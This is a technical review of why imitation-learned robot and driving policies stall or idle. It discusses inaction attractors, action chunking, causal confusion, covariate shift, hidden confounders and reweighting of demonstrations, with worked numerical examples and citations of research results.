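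These percentages don't show that idling caused the failures. A robot may also stop moving after it has knocked a glass out of reach, and that run would still count toward the percentages. The researchers don't report how many successful runs contained idling.

An arm can stall because its policy keeps issuing the same ineffective command, or because the policy switches between commands too quickly for the arm to make progress. To find out which was happening, Chen and colleagues measured how much the policy's sampled actions varied. The average variance was 0.00038 in idle states and 0.0023 in other states, about six times as high, so the stalled policy was repeating nearly the same command. This fits the idea of an inaction attractor, since the policy receives the same view again when the arm hasn't moved. It also suggests that sampling another action from the same policy will rarely free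 the arm, because the new action will be almost the same as the last.

### Pauses that people make, and stalls without them

When a demonstrator pauses for half a second before a grasp, a recording at 50 steps per second contains about 25 nearly identical frames, and the arm starts moving after only the last one. As at the red light, the data contains far more examples of staying still than of starting to move.

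The arm's situation is harder in one respect, because there may be no visible cue, like a green light, to start moving again. The demonstrator ends the pause once satisfied with the alignment, and the camera image may not change at that moment. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the right action during a pause depends on the time as well as the state of the scene.

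Chen and colleagues trained a policy for a real robot on data that contained no pauses, yet the policy idled in 90% of its failures. The data came from a million recorded runs of an expert policy, which was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and had access to information that a real robot wouldn't have. The robot's policy worked from camera images and other sensor readings.

They suggest two reasons: the real world looked and behaved differently from the simulation, and the robot's sensors couldn't always distinguish neighboring states that called for different actions. The second problem could stop an arm even if the expert always kept moving. Suppose the hand should move left in one state and right in another, but the two states look the same to the sensors. The prediction with the smallest average error may lie between the two movements, close to no movement.

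A policy can therefore stall even without an imbalance in its training data. This can happen if its output for some unfamiliar or ambiguous input happens to be close to "stay" and staying still keeps that input the same. Removing pauses can't fix this kind of stall, because the data doesn't contain any.

### The cost of filtering out small movements

For the simulated tasks, where the demonstrations did contain pauses, Chen and colleagues deleted the moments when successive actions were almost the same. They also made the policy carry out 40 steps, instead of the usual 20, before it looked at the scene again. Together, these changes cut the share of failures that involved idling from 84.9% to 3.5%.

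However, the changes often lowered the overall success rate, even after extensive tuning. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted actions were part of the difficult stages of the task. When a person lines up a peg with a hole, the last corrections may be tiny, and a filter based only on movement size can't distinguish them from hesitation. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) makes the related point that fine alignment depends on short critical segments, which fluent demonstrations compress into a few frames. Deleting even some of these frames could remove much of what the policy needs to learn.

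This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The filtered policy went longer between observations, which could also have reduced its precision.

A filter can be designed to spare the delicate parts of a demonstration. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a system that uses AI models to divide each demonstration into transit and precision phases, based on where the gripper is relative to the objects, and then speeds up mainly the transit. The resulting robot was much faster than a standard policy, but it also differed in its pretraining and control rate, so the comparison provides little evidence about the filter's own effect.

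### Nudging an idle arm

Chen and colleagues' own remedy leaves the pauses in the training data and waits for the robot to idle. When the detector finds an idle arm in simulation, it replaces the policy's command with a target partway back to the starting position:

target = 0.6 × current joint positions + 0.4 × starting joint positions

Backing the arm away gives the policy a different view, from which it may approach the task more successfully. On the real robot, the nudge raised the arm by five centimeters over half a second before the policy took over again. Neither version requires retraining.

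In simulation, nudging raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The gain was almost 10 points on the fruit bowl task but smaller on the insertion tasks, where objects often ended up in positions far from anything in the demonstrations, which moving the arm back doesn't correct. Adding random noise to the actions throughout a run helped less than nudging, so disturbing the arm specifically when it is idle seems to matter.

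An average gain of 4.4 points also suggests that idling was often only part of the problem. If a policy failed on 20% of its runs and 84.9% of those failures contained idling, about 17% of all runs would both fail and contain idling. With a gain of 4.4 points, only about a quarter of those runs would succeed instead. In the rest, the arm might have stalled again, or something might have gone wrong before it stopped.

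On the real robot, nudging raised the rate of successful insertion by 15 to 35 percentage points, depending on the connector. The effect is large but imprecise, because a gain of 15 points in 20 trials is three extra successes. The evidence for diffusion policies is weaker. In 60 simulated trials per task, successes rose from 28 to 34 on one task and from 35 to 38 on another, which could easily be chance.

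The nudged runs were also useful as training data. After the main policy had trained on successful runs from 5,000 of its own attempts per task, another 250 ordinary attempts barely improved it, but it kept improving with 250 nudged attempts. Training with the nudged attempts also made the actions that led to idling in failed runs less likely.

Nudging requires someone to choose thresholds, and these differed between the main policy, the diffusion policy and the real robot. Backing toward the start also works only if the policy can recover from there. *STEP* uses a similar remedy for arms held still by friction. When the commands barely change, its controller rescales them and adds a disturbance until the arm is moving again.

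### Predicting several actions at once

A policy can also get through a pause by making fewer decisions during it. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of future actions from one observation and carries out several of them before taking another observation. If a demonstrator paused for half a second, a one-second prediction made during the pause will include the movement that ended it, so the arm can wait and then start moving as part of a single plan.

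Zhao and colleagues popularized this approach with Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). They found that earlier policies, which predicted one action at a time, could "pause indefinitely" in certain states. On two simulated tasks, ACT's average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. The gain can't be attributed to fewer pauses alone, because a policy that makes fewer decisions also has fewer chances to compound its errors. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that two older methods often got stuck on real robots unless someone had removed the idle actions from the training data.

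Long chunks slow an arm's reactions, because it can't respond to a slipping object until it takes a new observation. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best on most of their tasks, and Zhao and colleagues saw success dip slightly with chunks of 200 or 400. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that success drops severely when newer policies execute too many steps, because errors accumulate without visual feedback.

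The best length also changes during a task. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) presents a method that automatically uses more steps when the arm is reaching across open space and fewer when it is grasping or placing. But people tend to pause just before grasping or placing, so the robot needs to commit for longer there to get through the pause, even though it also needs to look often to be precise.

*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains that a policy can predict many more steps (its prediction horizon) than it executes before predicting again (its execution horizon). Suppose the first movement in a predicted chunk comes at step m, and the robot executes e steps. The arm moves only if m is no larger than e. Otherwise, the arm is still motionless when the policy predicts again, so a policy that always gives the same output for the same input produces the same plan and never reaches step m.

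*VREgo* (Yu, 2026) describes a policy that stalled in the middle of a task. The policy had learned from recordings of a person's hand and controlled a simulated arm, which had to put a block on a tray and then stack a cube on the block. The arm placed the block in 94 of 100 test layouts but completed both moves in only two. In 49 layouts, it held the block on the tray until time ran out.

In one test layout that Yu examined in detail, 144 of the policy's 155 predictions included opening the gripper, always at step 48 of 50. But the robot executed only eight steps before predicting again, so it never reached that step. In the demonstrations, the hand typically stayed still for about a second between setting an object down and letting go.

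The policy was also copying its current state. One of its inputs recorded whether the gripper was open or closed. When Yu flipped this input, the first predicted gripper state flipped in 146 of 155 predictions. Blanking the camera image had no effect on that predicted state.

After Yu removed still frames and adjusted the recorded hand paths, the retrained policy kept holding the block until the end in only 5.5 of 100 layouts on average. Adding a rule that the robot must complete any planned release eliminated these stalls. Even then, the robot completed both moves in only about 25 layouts, mostly because it failed to pick up the cube.

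### Vision-language-action models in 2026

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on models pretrained on images and text and follow written commands. They can halt because the arm has to wait while the model computes its next chunk of actions. *Streaming VLA* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduced this waiting time by a factor of 6.5 by overlapping computation with movement. These halts end when the computation finishes, whereas a stall learned through imitation can continue.

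These models can still learn to stall. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost robot arm. Two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, were vision-language-action models. The arm stayed still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the start of the demonstrations, so the experiment tested starting a task rather than continuing one. The table shows how far ahead each policy planned and how often the arm never started.

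| Policy | Time predicted | Time executed | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 0 of 300 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 106 of 110 |
| SmolVLA | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 94 of 200 |
| π0.5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 0 of 310 |

The first three rows fit the explanation above. Only ACT's chunks were longer than the typical opening pause, and ACT always started. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, many of the chunks they learned to copy from the starting position contained no movement. Cutting the pause from the demonstrations reduced Diffusion Policy's failures to start to 15 of 150 runs. But π0.5 planned no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, and Cowling has no explanation for this.

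Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds failed to start 8, 7, 4 and 0 times out of 10. When the arm did start, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 for ACT, and one start in ten took more than 16 seconds. We would expect such late starts if each new prediction had only a small chance of getting the arm moving.

Stalls in longer tasks may have another cause. Tao and colleagues saw two policies, one of them a vision-language-action model, stall on tasks that combine several skills. In 500 stalled states, the researchers replaced the overall instruction with the next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." The policies then completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often. Rewording the original instruction made little difference, so the gain came from naming the right step.

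This suggests that some stalled policies have the necessary skill but don't select it. But that can't explain most of the stalls. The improvement was 10.5 percentage points, from roughly 3% to 13%, so most attempts still made no progress within the 320 steps allowed. Naming the next step throughout an episode even lowered one policy's overall success rate, from 47.4% to 41.9%.

A detector that watches only the joints would miss robots that move without making progress. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which lists deadlocks among the failures of current models, estimates progress from π0.5's internal activations. The researchers trained a simple linear readout on successful runs to predict the fraction of the task remaining, then compared its estimate with the fraction that should remain after that much time. If a robot gets stuck halfway, the estimate should stay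 near one half while the expected value keeps falling, so the gap grows.

The resulting monitor gave a failed run a higher warning score than a successful one about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real robots, where guessing would give 50%. It responds to any kind of delay, so it can't distinguish a robot that has stopped from one that keeps dropping the object.

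## Is the fault causal confusion or a shift in the data the policy meets?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for policies that predict an expert well but get stuck when they act. One is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on an input that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Another is covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it to inputs that were rare in the recordings. The third is that the expert may have been reacting to something the policy can't see. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice about whether to collect more data, train a larger network or remove inputs.

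### The brake light and the pedestrian

De Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion by imagining two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on, which reverses cause and effect.

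A made-up example shows why training can favor this mistake. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ten times in 1,000 frames and stays for ten frames each time. The expert brakes on exactly those 100 frames, and the brake light lags by one frame.

| | Brake light off | Brake light on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road | 10 frames, expert brakes | 90 frames, expert brakes |
| Road clear | 890 frames, expert doesn't brake | 10 frames, expert doesn't brake |

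The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on only 20 frames, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that followed it would never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If something else applied the brakes, the car would never release them.

De Haan and colleagues analyze such cases with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some of the policy's inputs have arrows to the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables, which correlate with the action but don't influence it. The brake light is a nuisance variable. It correlates with braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, when the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver was already braking. Such a common cause is called a confounder.

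The notation do(x) means setting x from outside instead of observing it. In the table, P(brake | light on) is 90%, because the expert brakes on 90 of the 100 frames where the light is on. P(brake | do(light on)) is the chance that the expert would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand at a random moment. Switching it by hand removes every arrow into the light in the graph. The expert ignores the light, so this probability is 10%, the share of all frames that contain a pedestrian.

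When a policy takes over the driving, it changes what causes inputs such as the brake light. De Haan and colleagues treat this change as an intervention on the inputs and argue that only a policy that relies on the true causes of the expert's actions will be robust to it. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy needs the correct causal graph to predict the expert's actions correctly under every such intervention.

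Recordings may not be enough to find that graph. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The test checks whether an input still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, while the nuisance variable added 0.027. The test couldn't pick out the causes because the previous state and action already determined almost all of the current state. The researchers therefore intervened by running candidate policies or asking the expert for more labels.

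"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" demonstrated the problem on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. For each task, one policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a small number drawn on the screen. The other policy received the normal game image or, in the first two tasks, random noise in place of the previous action. Both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted, the policy with the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, it scored lower than the other policy despite having lower held-out error.

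This evidence is cleaner than that from most driving comparisons, because the two policies had identical networks and demonstrations and differed only in that input. It shows that an extra input can ruin a policy without held-out evaluation revealing the problem. The scores don't measure how often the policies got stuck.

### When the policy can see every cause

Spencer and colleagues reject the diagnosis of causal confusion. In the technical sense, everything the policy observes (s) and the expert's action (a) are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the supposed confounder was the previous state and action. The policy observes both, so Spencer and colleagues found no true confounding.

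The brake light table supports them. If the policy's inputs show whether a pedestrian is in the road, the light doesn't help predict braking, because the expert brakes on every frame with a pedestrian and on no others. A policy that learned all four cells of the table would drive properly with the dashboard in view. The gap between 90% and 10% appears only when the light is considered on its own. The two papers are therefore less opposed than they seem, because the light is misleading by itself but all the inputs together are enough to predict the expert correctly.

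Spencer and colleagues conclude that behavior cloning would succeed with unlimited data, recordings that cover every situation, and a model that can represent the expert. If it fails, at least one of these is missing, and the errors can collect in the few situations where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the 20 frames above where the light and the pedestrian disagree. Feedback from the policy's own actions leads it into those situations far more often than the expert encounters them.

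Experiments by Spencer and colleagues suggest that giving a policy its previous action need not harm it, at least on easy tasks. They cloned experts from 25 demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, where a higher score is better, the cloned policy averaged −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. De Haan and colleagues had found that the previous action hurt performance on the same task. Spencer and colleagues say they also got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks when they repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly.

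On harder tasks, adding the previous action lowered the average score, from 5,349 to 4,451 on a two-legged walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 on a four-legged robot. Scores on both varied so widely that the drops could be due to chance. Spencer and colleagues think these benchmarks don't reproduce the compounding errors that people see on real robots because the tasks are too easy.

### How quickly mistakes add up

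Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the table, T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error rate on situations from the expert's recordings. C is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit everywhere the policy goes? | Worst-case extra cost of cloning |
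|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Close to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

A one-minute drive at ten frames a second has T = 600 frames. Suppose the policy errs on one frame in 1,000, so ε = 0.001. If mistakes didn't affect later frames, we would expect Tε = 0.6 wrong frames per drive. In the worst case, where one mistake can lead to errors for the rest of the drive, T²ε = 360, and more than half the frames are wrong.

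The Goldilocks bound depends on how much more often the policy meets a situation than the expert does. Suppose the expert spends one frame of the drive stopped at a green light with the road clear, while a stalled policy spends 300. C is then at least 300. If the cost is the number of frames on which the policy and the expert disagree, u is 1, and with C at 300 the bound is 600 × 300 × 0.001 = 180 wrong frames.

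If an expert labels the situations that the policy reaches, the bound falls to uTε. Here ε is the error rate in those situations, so a policy that is stalled for half the drive can't have an ε of 0.1%. Training now directly targets the errors the policy makes while driving. The factor u is the harm one error does if the expert then takes over. If harm is measured in lost time, u is small for stalls, because a car that wrongly waits for one frame loses only a tenth of a second. It is large for errors that the expert can't correct, such as driving off a bridge.

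The T² bound is less general than it once seemed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for a given number of demonstrations, a policy's worst-case shortfall in total reward relative to the expert can grow only in proportion to T, even without further labels from the expert during training. The result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. It also requires that the expert always act the same way in the same state and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, access to an expert during training can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

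However, this proof assumes that the model can represent the expert, which Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime. It doesn't cover a car that can't make out the traffic light. Codevilla and colleagues also trained their cars on absolute error instead of the logarithmic loss.

### When the expert knows something the policy doesn't

Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game to explain how this happens. One box contains a prize and another a frog, and the expert knows where the prize is, so always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

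In these recordings, every opened box contains a prize. A model that learns from them doesn't know where the prize is, so it will choose a box at random and then predict with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true chance is 50%. It treats its own choice as good evidence about the prize, as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, so that P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) stays at one half.

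Over repeated choices, this error can make a model keep doing the same thing. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The odds that arm 3 is the best, against any one of the others, are then:

- Own action treated as evidence: (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2
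- Own action treated as an intervention: 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

Each arm started with a 20% chance of being the best. If the model treats its action as evidence, a loss on arm 3 raises its estimate that arm 3 is the best to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, when the correct estimate is 8%. Each further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds, so after five losses in a row the model assigns arm 3 an 89% chance of being the best.

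In one 20-round run, this model pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. It also settled on a wrong arm in a second run, but found the right one in a third. In three more runs, the model treated its actions as interventions, and it mostly chose the best arm by the end of each. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on them.

Ortega and colleagues point out that a larger model or dataset does not remove this bias. The model has learned the recordings correctly, but the expert in them had information the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with a stock trader who acts on private information. A model trained on the trader's records predicts a profit from any trade it makes. Douglas and colleagues also prove that repeatedly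 retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion.

A policy driving a car with a poor view of a traffic light has a similar problem. An expert who is sitting still has probably seen a red light, but the policy's own stillness gives it no new information about the light. In the earlier red-light example, the visual cue for green fired on 95% of go frames and 5% of stay frames, yet the chance of a go at speed zero was still only about 9%.

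Now add 200 frames of driving after the light changes, and suppose that the cue is just as reliable there and that the expert's choice depends only on the light. Go is then the right action on 201 of 400 frames. If somebody halted the car at a random moment, its speed would reveal nothing about the light, and the cue alone would put the chance of a go at

P(go | do(speed = 0), cue) = (201 × 0.95) / (201 × 0.95 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

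The policy learns 9% because a speed of zero is evidence of a red light in the recordings. If the cue were perfect, the speed would add no information and the two probabilities would be the same. This agrees with Ortega and colleagues, who expect the delusion to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### How a hidden cause produces a shift

A hidden cause and covariate shift can both be part of the same failure. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tested a similar five-armed machine with many levels of noise in the feedback and in the expert's choices. Where cloning failed, the learner picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. A small change in either noise level could make cloning fail where it had succeeded.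 A learner that treated its own pulls as interventions succeeded wherever the feedback carried any information.

The shift is in the history the learner receives. The earlier pulls in the recordings were mostly correct, but the learner's own first pull is usually wrong. When Swamy and colleagues made the expert err more often, cloning worked across a wider range of noise levels in the feedback. This fits Spencer and colleagues' analysis, because a less accurate expert visits more of the situations the learner gets into, which lowers C.

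Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated two-legged runner. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding a history of the last five steps made behavior cloning worse on average, even though it should have helped the learner work out the target. The same history didn't sharply reduce performance when the expert labeled the learner's own runs. Whether history helps therefore seems to depend on whether the policy trains on the expert's runs or its own.

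Their theory covers hidden facts that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as a target speed. It also requires that the learner can recover from early mistakes. A traffic light changes while the car is waiting, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply directly to the inertia problem.

More recent evidence from robotics also points to poor coverage. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit code from a history of camera images. They then added a training objective to predict how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which determines the next press. This improved the count on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs, counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

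Training the network to represent the right cause was therefore not enough, apparently because it had learned to recognize the count from details that were reliable only in the expert's runs. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the limited range of histories in the demonstrations. Their test is strong because the network was trained on the true count, but it covers a single task and doesn't measure stalling.

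### What each explanation predicts for the stopped car

None of the papers sets out a full list of predictions for a car that won't restart, but their arguments imply the following.

| Possible remedy | If the cause is confusion over inputs | If the cause is shift and every cause is visible | If the cause is hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More recordings | Help slowly or not at all | Help if they cover enough restarts | Don't help |
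| A larger network | Doesn't help by itself | Helps if the old one couldn't represent the expert | Helps only if it gets more information from the image |
| Removing speed | Helps if speed is a nuisance variable | May help by weakening the feedback | May help by hiding the policy's own past actions |

Speed is harder to classify than the brake light. Codevilla and colleagues' expert tried to hold a steady speed on straight roads, so its current speed influenced how much throttle it used. But a speed of zero wasn't the reason it waited at a red light. Because speed is a true cause in one situation and a misleading clue in another, a graph that only marks each input as a cause or a nuisance can't represent it. Removing the speed input may not fix the problem either, since the TransFuser policy seems to have got stuck without one.

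Codevilla and colleagues found that more data sometimes made stalling worse, which none of the explanations straightforwardly predicts. On empty roads, ten times as much data sharply increased timeouts when both the town and the weather were new, but reduced them when only the town was new.

Covariate shift can explain the increase if the extra recordings, all from one small town, lowered the average error but taught the network little about rare restarts. An unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather also shifts the data, and would do so even if the policy's actions had no effect on its inputs.

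The hidden-cause explanation also fits the increase. If the network can't recognize traffic lights well in unfamiliar conditions, the light is partly hidden and the policy relies more on speed. With more recordings, the policy would then learn more precisely how reliably a stopped expert stays stopped. This would explain why the damage was worst in the least familiar setting, but not why more data helped in the new town with familiar weather.

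Codevilla and colleagues blamed causal confusion caused by dataset bias. This diagnosis describes the link the policy learned between low speed and no throttle, but it doesn't explain why ten times as much data would strengthen that link in one setting and not in another.

A better test would vary the amount of data and the policy's view of the light separately. If giving the policy the true state of the light eliminated the stalls, poor perception would be the likely cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues came close to this test with a planner that didn't have to rely on cameras, and it still did worse with a speed input. This suggests that speed can mislead a policy even when perception is nearly perfect, although they didn't count stalls in that comparison.

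### What the choice of explanation changes

Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. De Haan and colleagues describe causal confusion as an effect of distributional shift, their term for covariate shift. Spencer and colleagues agree that policies come to rely on inputs that predict the expert's actions well but become unreliable when the policy is deployed. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a confounder. Swamy and colleagues treat hidden context as an unobserved confounder, but *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) classifies their setting as one without hidden confounders, since the expert can see the context.

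Guo and colleagues apply the term "causal confusion" to a different setup, in which a small network learns to correct a fixed robot policy. Its training target is a human operator's action minus the fixed policy's action. They prove that if the network also receives the fixed policy's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, because the network can cancel that action exactly. They note that no amount of data removes this shortcut. But a clone of the operator could still work well with enough data. In practice, the small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. That problem is closer to the limited data and inadequate models that Spencer and colleagues describe.

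The remedy depends on whether the policy's inputs include what the expert was reacting to. If they do, the probabilities in the recordings are the right ones to learn, and better coverage or a better network should bring the policy closer to them. Otherwise, even a perfect estimate of those probabilities can leave a car stopped at a green light, and the policy needs better sensors or training that accounts for its own actions.

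This also determines what reweighting can achieve. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) observes that methods for covariate shift change which situations count most in training but keep the same target, the expert's action given what the policy observes. In the red-light example, counting every stopped frame ten times would leave the chance of a go at 9%. Giving a weight of 199 to only the frames where the expert sets off would raise it to 95%, because this weighting depends on the expert's action and so changes the target.

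## Does rebalancing or reweighting the demonstrations work?

If a policy stays stopped because its training data has 199 stay frames for every go frame, an obvious remedy is to change that ratio or give the go frames more weight. Experiments in driving, robotics and a video game have mostly found that this raises success rates when the method picks the right frames. Few measured whether the policy stalled less, and in the main driving experiment most of the improvement seems to have come from fewer crashes.

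### Four ways to change the balance

Filtering deletes some of the examples. At the red light, deleting 198 of the 199 stay frames would leave one of each kind. Resampling keeps all the recordings but draws from them unevenly, so that training shows the policy the go frame as often as all the stay frames together. Class weights multiply the error on each frame by a number that depends on the recorded action:

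minimize over θ: Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ), where wᵢ = N / N(aᵢ)

Here N is the number of frames, and N(aᵢ) is the number of those frames with the same action as frame i. At the red light, the go frame gets a weight of 200 and each stay frame gets a weight of about 1, a ratio of 199 to 1. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) note in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that people often use a softer version, such as the square root of these weights, which would make the ratio about 14 to 1.

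These three methods are closely related. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it that many times. Deleting stay frames at random also leads to the same probabilities on average, but leaves the policy fewer examples to learn from.

Focal loss works without a count of each action. As Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, it reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies well. If p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, the ordinary logarithmic loss is −log p, and a common form of focal loss is

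−(1 − p)² log p.

If the policy that sees only speed has learned to predict a 0.5% chance of a go, focal loss keeps 99% of the ordinary loss on the go frame but only 0.0025% on each stay frame. This pushes the policy toward going, but the stay frames regain some weight as it becomes less sure of them. The loss is smallest when the predicted chance of a go is about 12%. For the policy that also sees the cue for a green light, the predicted chance of a go when the cue fires rises from 9% to about 29%, so staying is still the most likely action.

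### What a heavier go frame does at the red light

Class weights can have a larger effect. Suppose the go frame has weight w and the policy always picks the most likely action. When the cue fires, the odds of go against stay are w × 0.95 / 9.95, so the policy goes if w is above 10.5. When the cue is silent, the odds are w × 0.05 / 189.05, so the policy goes only if w is above 3,781. A policy trained with w below 10.5 therefore never goes, one with w between 10.5 and 3,781 goes only when the cue fires, and one with w above 3,781 always goes.

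| Weight on the go frame | What the policy does | Chance of going on the first green frame | Chance of a false start during the red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10.5 | Never goes | 0 | 0 |
| 10.5 to 3,781 | Goes when the cue fires | 95% | 99.996% |
| Above 3,781 | Always goes | 100% | 100% |

A weight of 199 falls in the middle row, so the car no longer gets stuck on green. But the cue also fires on 5% of red frames, so it will almost certainly fire at least once in 199 of them (the probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁹⁹). To keep the risk of a false start below 1%, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.005% per frame, or one false alarm in 33 minutes of red lights. No weight can achieve that, because the weight doesn't affect how often the policy misreads the light.

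This calculation assumes that the cue fails independently on each frame. If the cue were instead right or wrong for the whole of each light, the car would run only 5% of red lights, but it would stay stopped through 5% of green ones.

A real network's reading of the light also varies in strength, and a weight moves the cutoff at which the reading counts as green. Suppose the readings for red and green follow two bell curves of equal width and stay constant during each light. If a cutoff halfway between the curves gives the 5% error rates above, a stricter one that lets the car run only 1% of red lights leaves it stuck at 17% of green ones. A looser cutoff can reverse those two figures. Changing the weights therefore reduces missed starts only by increasing false starts, or the reverse. Reducing both requires a better cue that moves the curves further apart.

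*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) reports a similar result for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. In simulations, reweighting mainly shifted the model's cutoff and hardly changed how it combined the inputs. The training changes that made Sudhakar and colleagues' driving policy overshoot fewer red lights also made it wrongly stop at more green ones, which may be the same trade-off.

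A policy can get a better cue by observing several frames. If the cue fails independently on each frame, a policy that waits for it to fire four times in a row has about a 0.1% chance of a false start, and it usually starts moving within a second of the light turning green. However, this requires a history of images, which can bring back the copycat problem.

### Weighting the moments when the expert changes action

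Class weights treat all frames with a rare action alike, including the many on which the expert is only continuing it. In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues instead gave extra weight to changepoints, the frames where the expert's action is hard to predict from its earlier actions. To find them, they trained a small network, ψ, to predict the next action from past actions alone, without images or speed. The squared error of its prediction is the frame's action prediction error:

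APEₜ = (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)²

At the red light, this error would be close to zero during the wait and jump when the expert starts moving. For driving, the researchers treated the 10% of frames with the largest errors as changepoints and gave them a weight of 5. The other frames had a weight of 1, so the changepoints made up 36% of the total weight. Scoring the frames took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset.

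They tested the method on NoCrash in dense traffic, with policies that received the current image and the previous six. They compared it with class weights over six groups of expert actions, and with boosting, which repeatedly retrains a policy with more weight on the frames it got wrong. The collisions and average speeds in the table are for policies with a speed input.

| Policy | Success with speed input | Success without speed input | Collisions per 100 trips | Average speed |
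|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, no weights | 33.0% | 25.7% | 52 | 11.8 km/h |
| History, changepoint weights | 43.4% | 36.8% | 43 | 14.9 km/h |
| History, class weights | 20.3% | 14.7% | 26 | 9.2 km/h |
| History, boosting | 3.0% | 10.0% | 19 | 1.9 km/h |
| Single image, no weights | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48 | 15.6 km/h |

Changepoint weights raised success by about ten percentage points both with and without the speed input. With the speed input, the weighted history policy only matched the policy that saw a single image. Wen and colleagues suggest that in this test a history mainly added the car's speed, which the single-image policy already had. Without the speed input, the weighted history policy was clearly the best. Weights from a general-purpose changepoint detector did worse than no weights, with 28.7% success when the policy had a speed input. Additional training on 120,000 expert labels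 for situations the policy had reached gave 35.2% success.

The benchmark doesn't count stalls, but they can be roughly estimated from the collisions. The unweighted history policy with a speed input succeeded on 33 trips in 100 and had 52 collisions. If each collision ended a different trip, about 15 trips failed in some other way, probably by running out of time. With changepoint weights, about 14 did. For the policy without a speed input, the number was about 13 before weighting and 18 after. The extra successes therefore seem to have come from fewer crashes, not fewer stalls.

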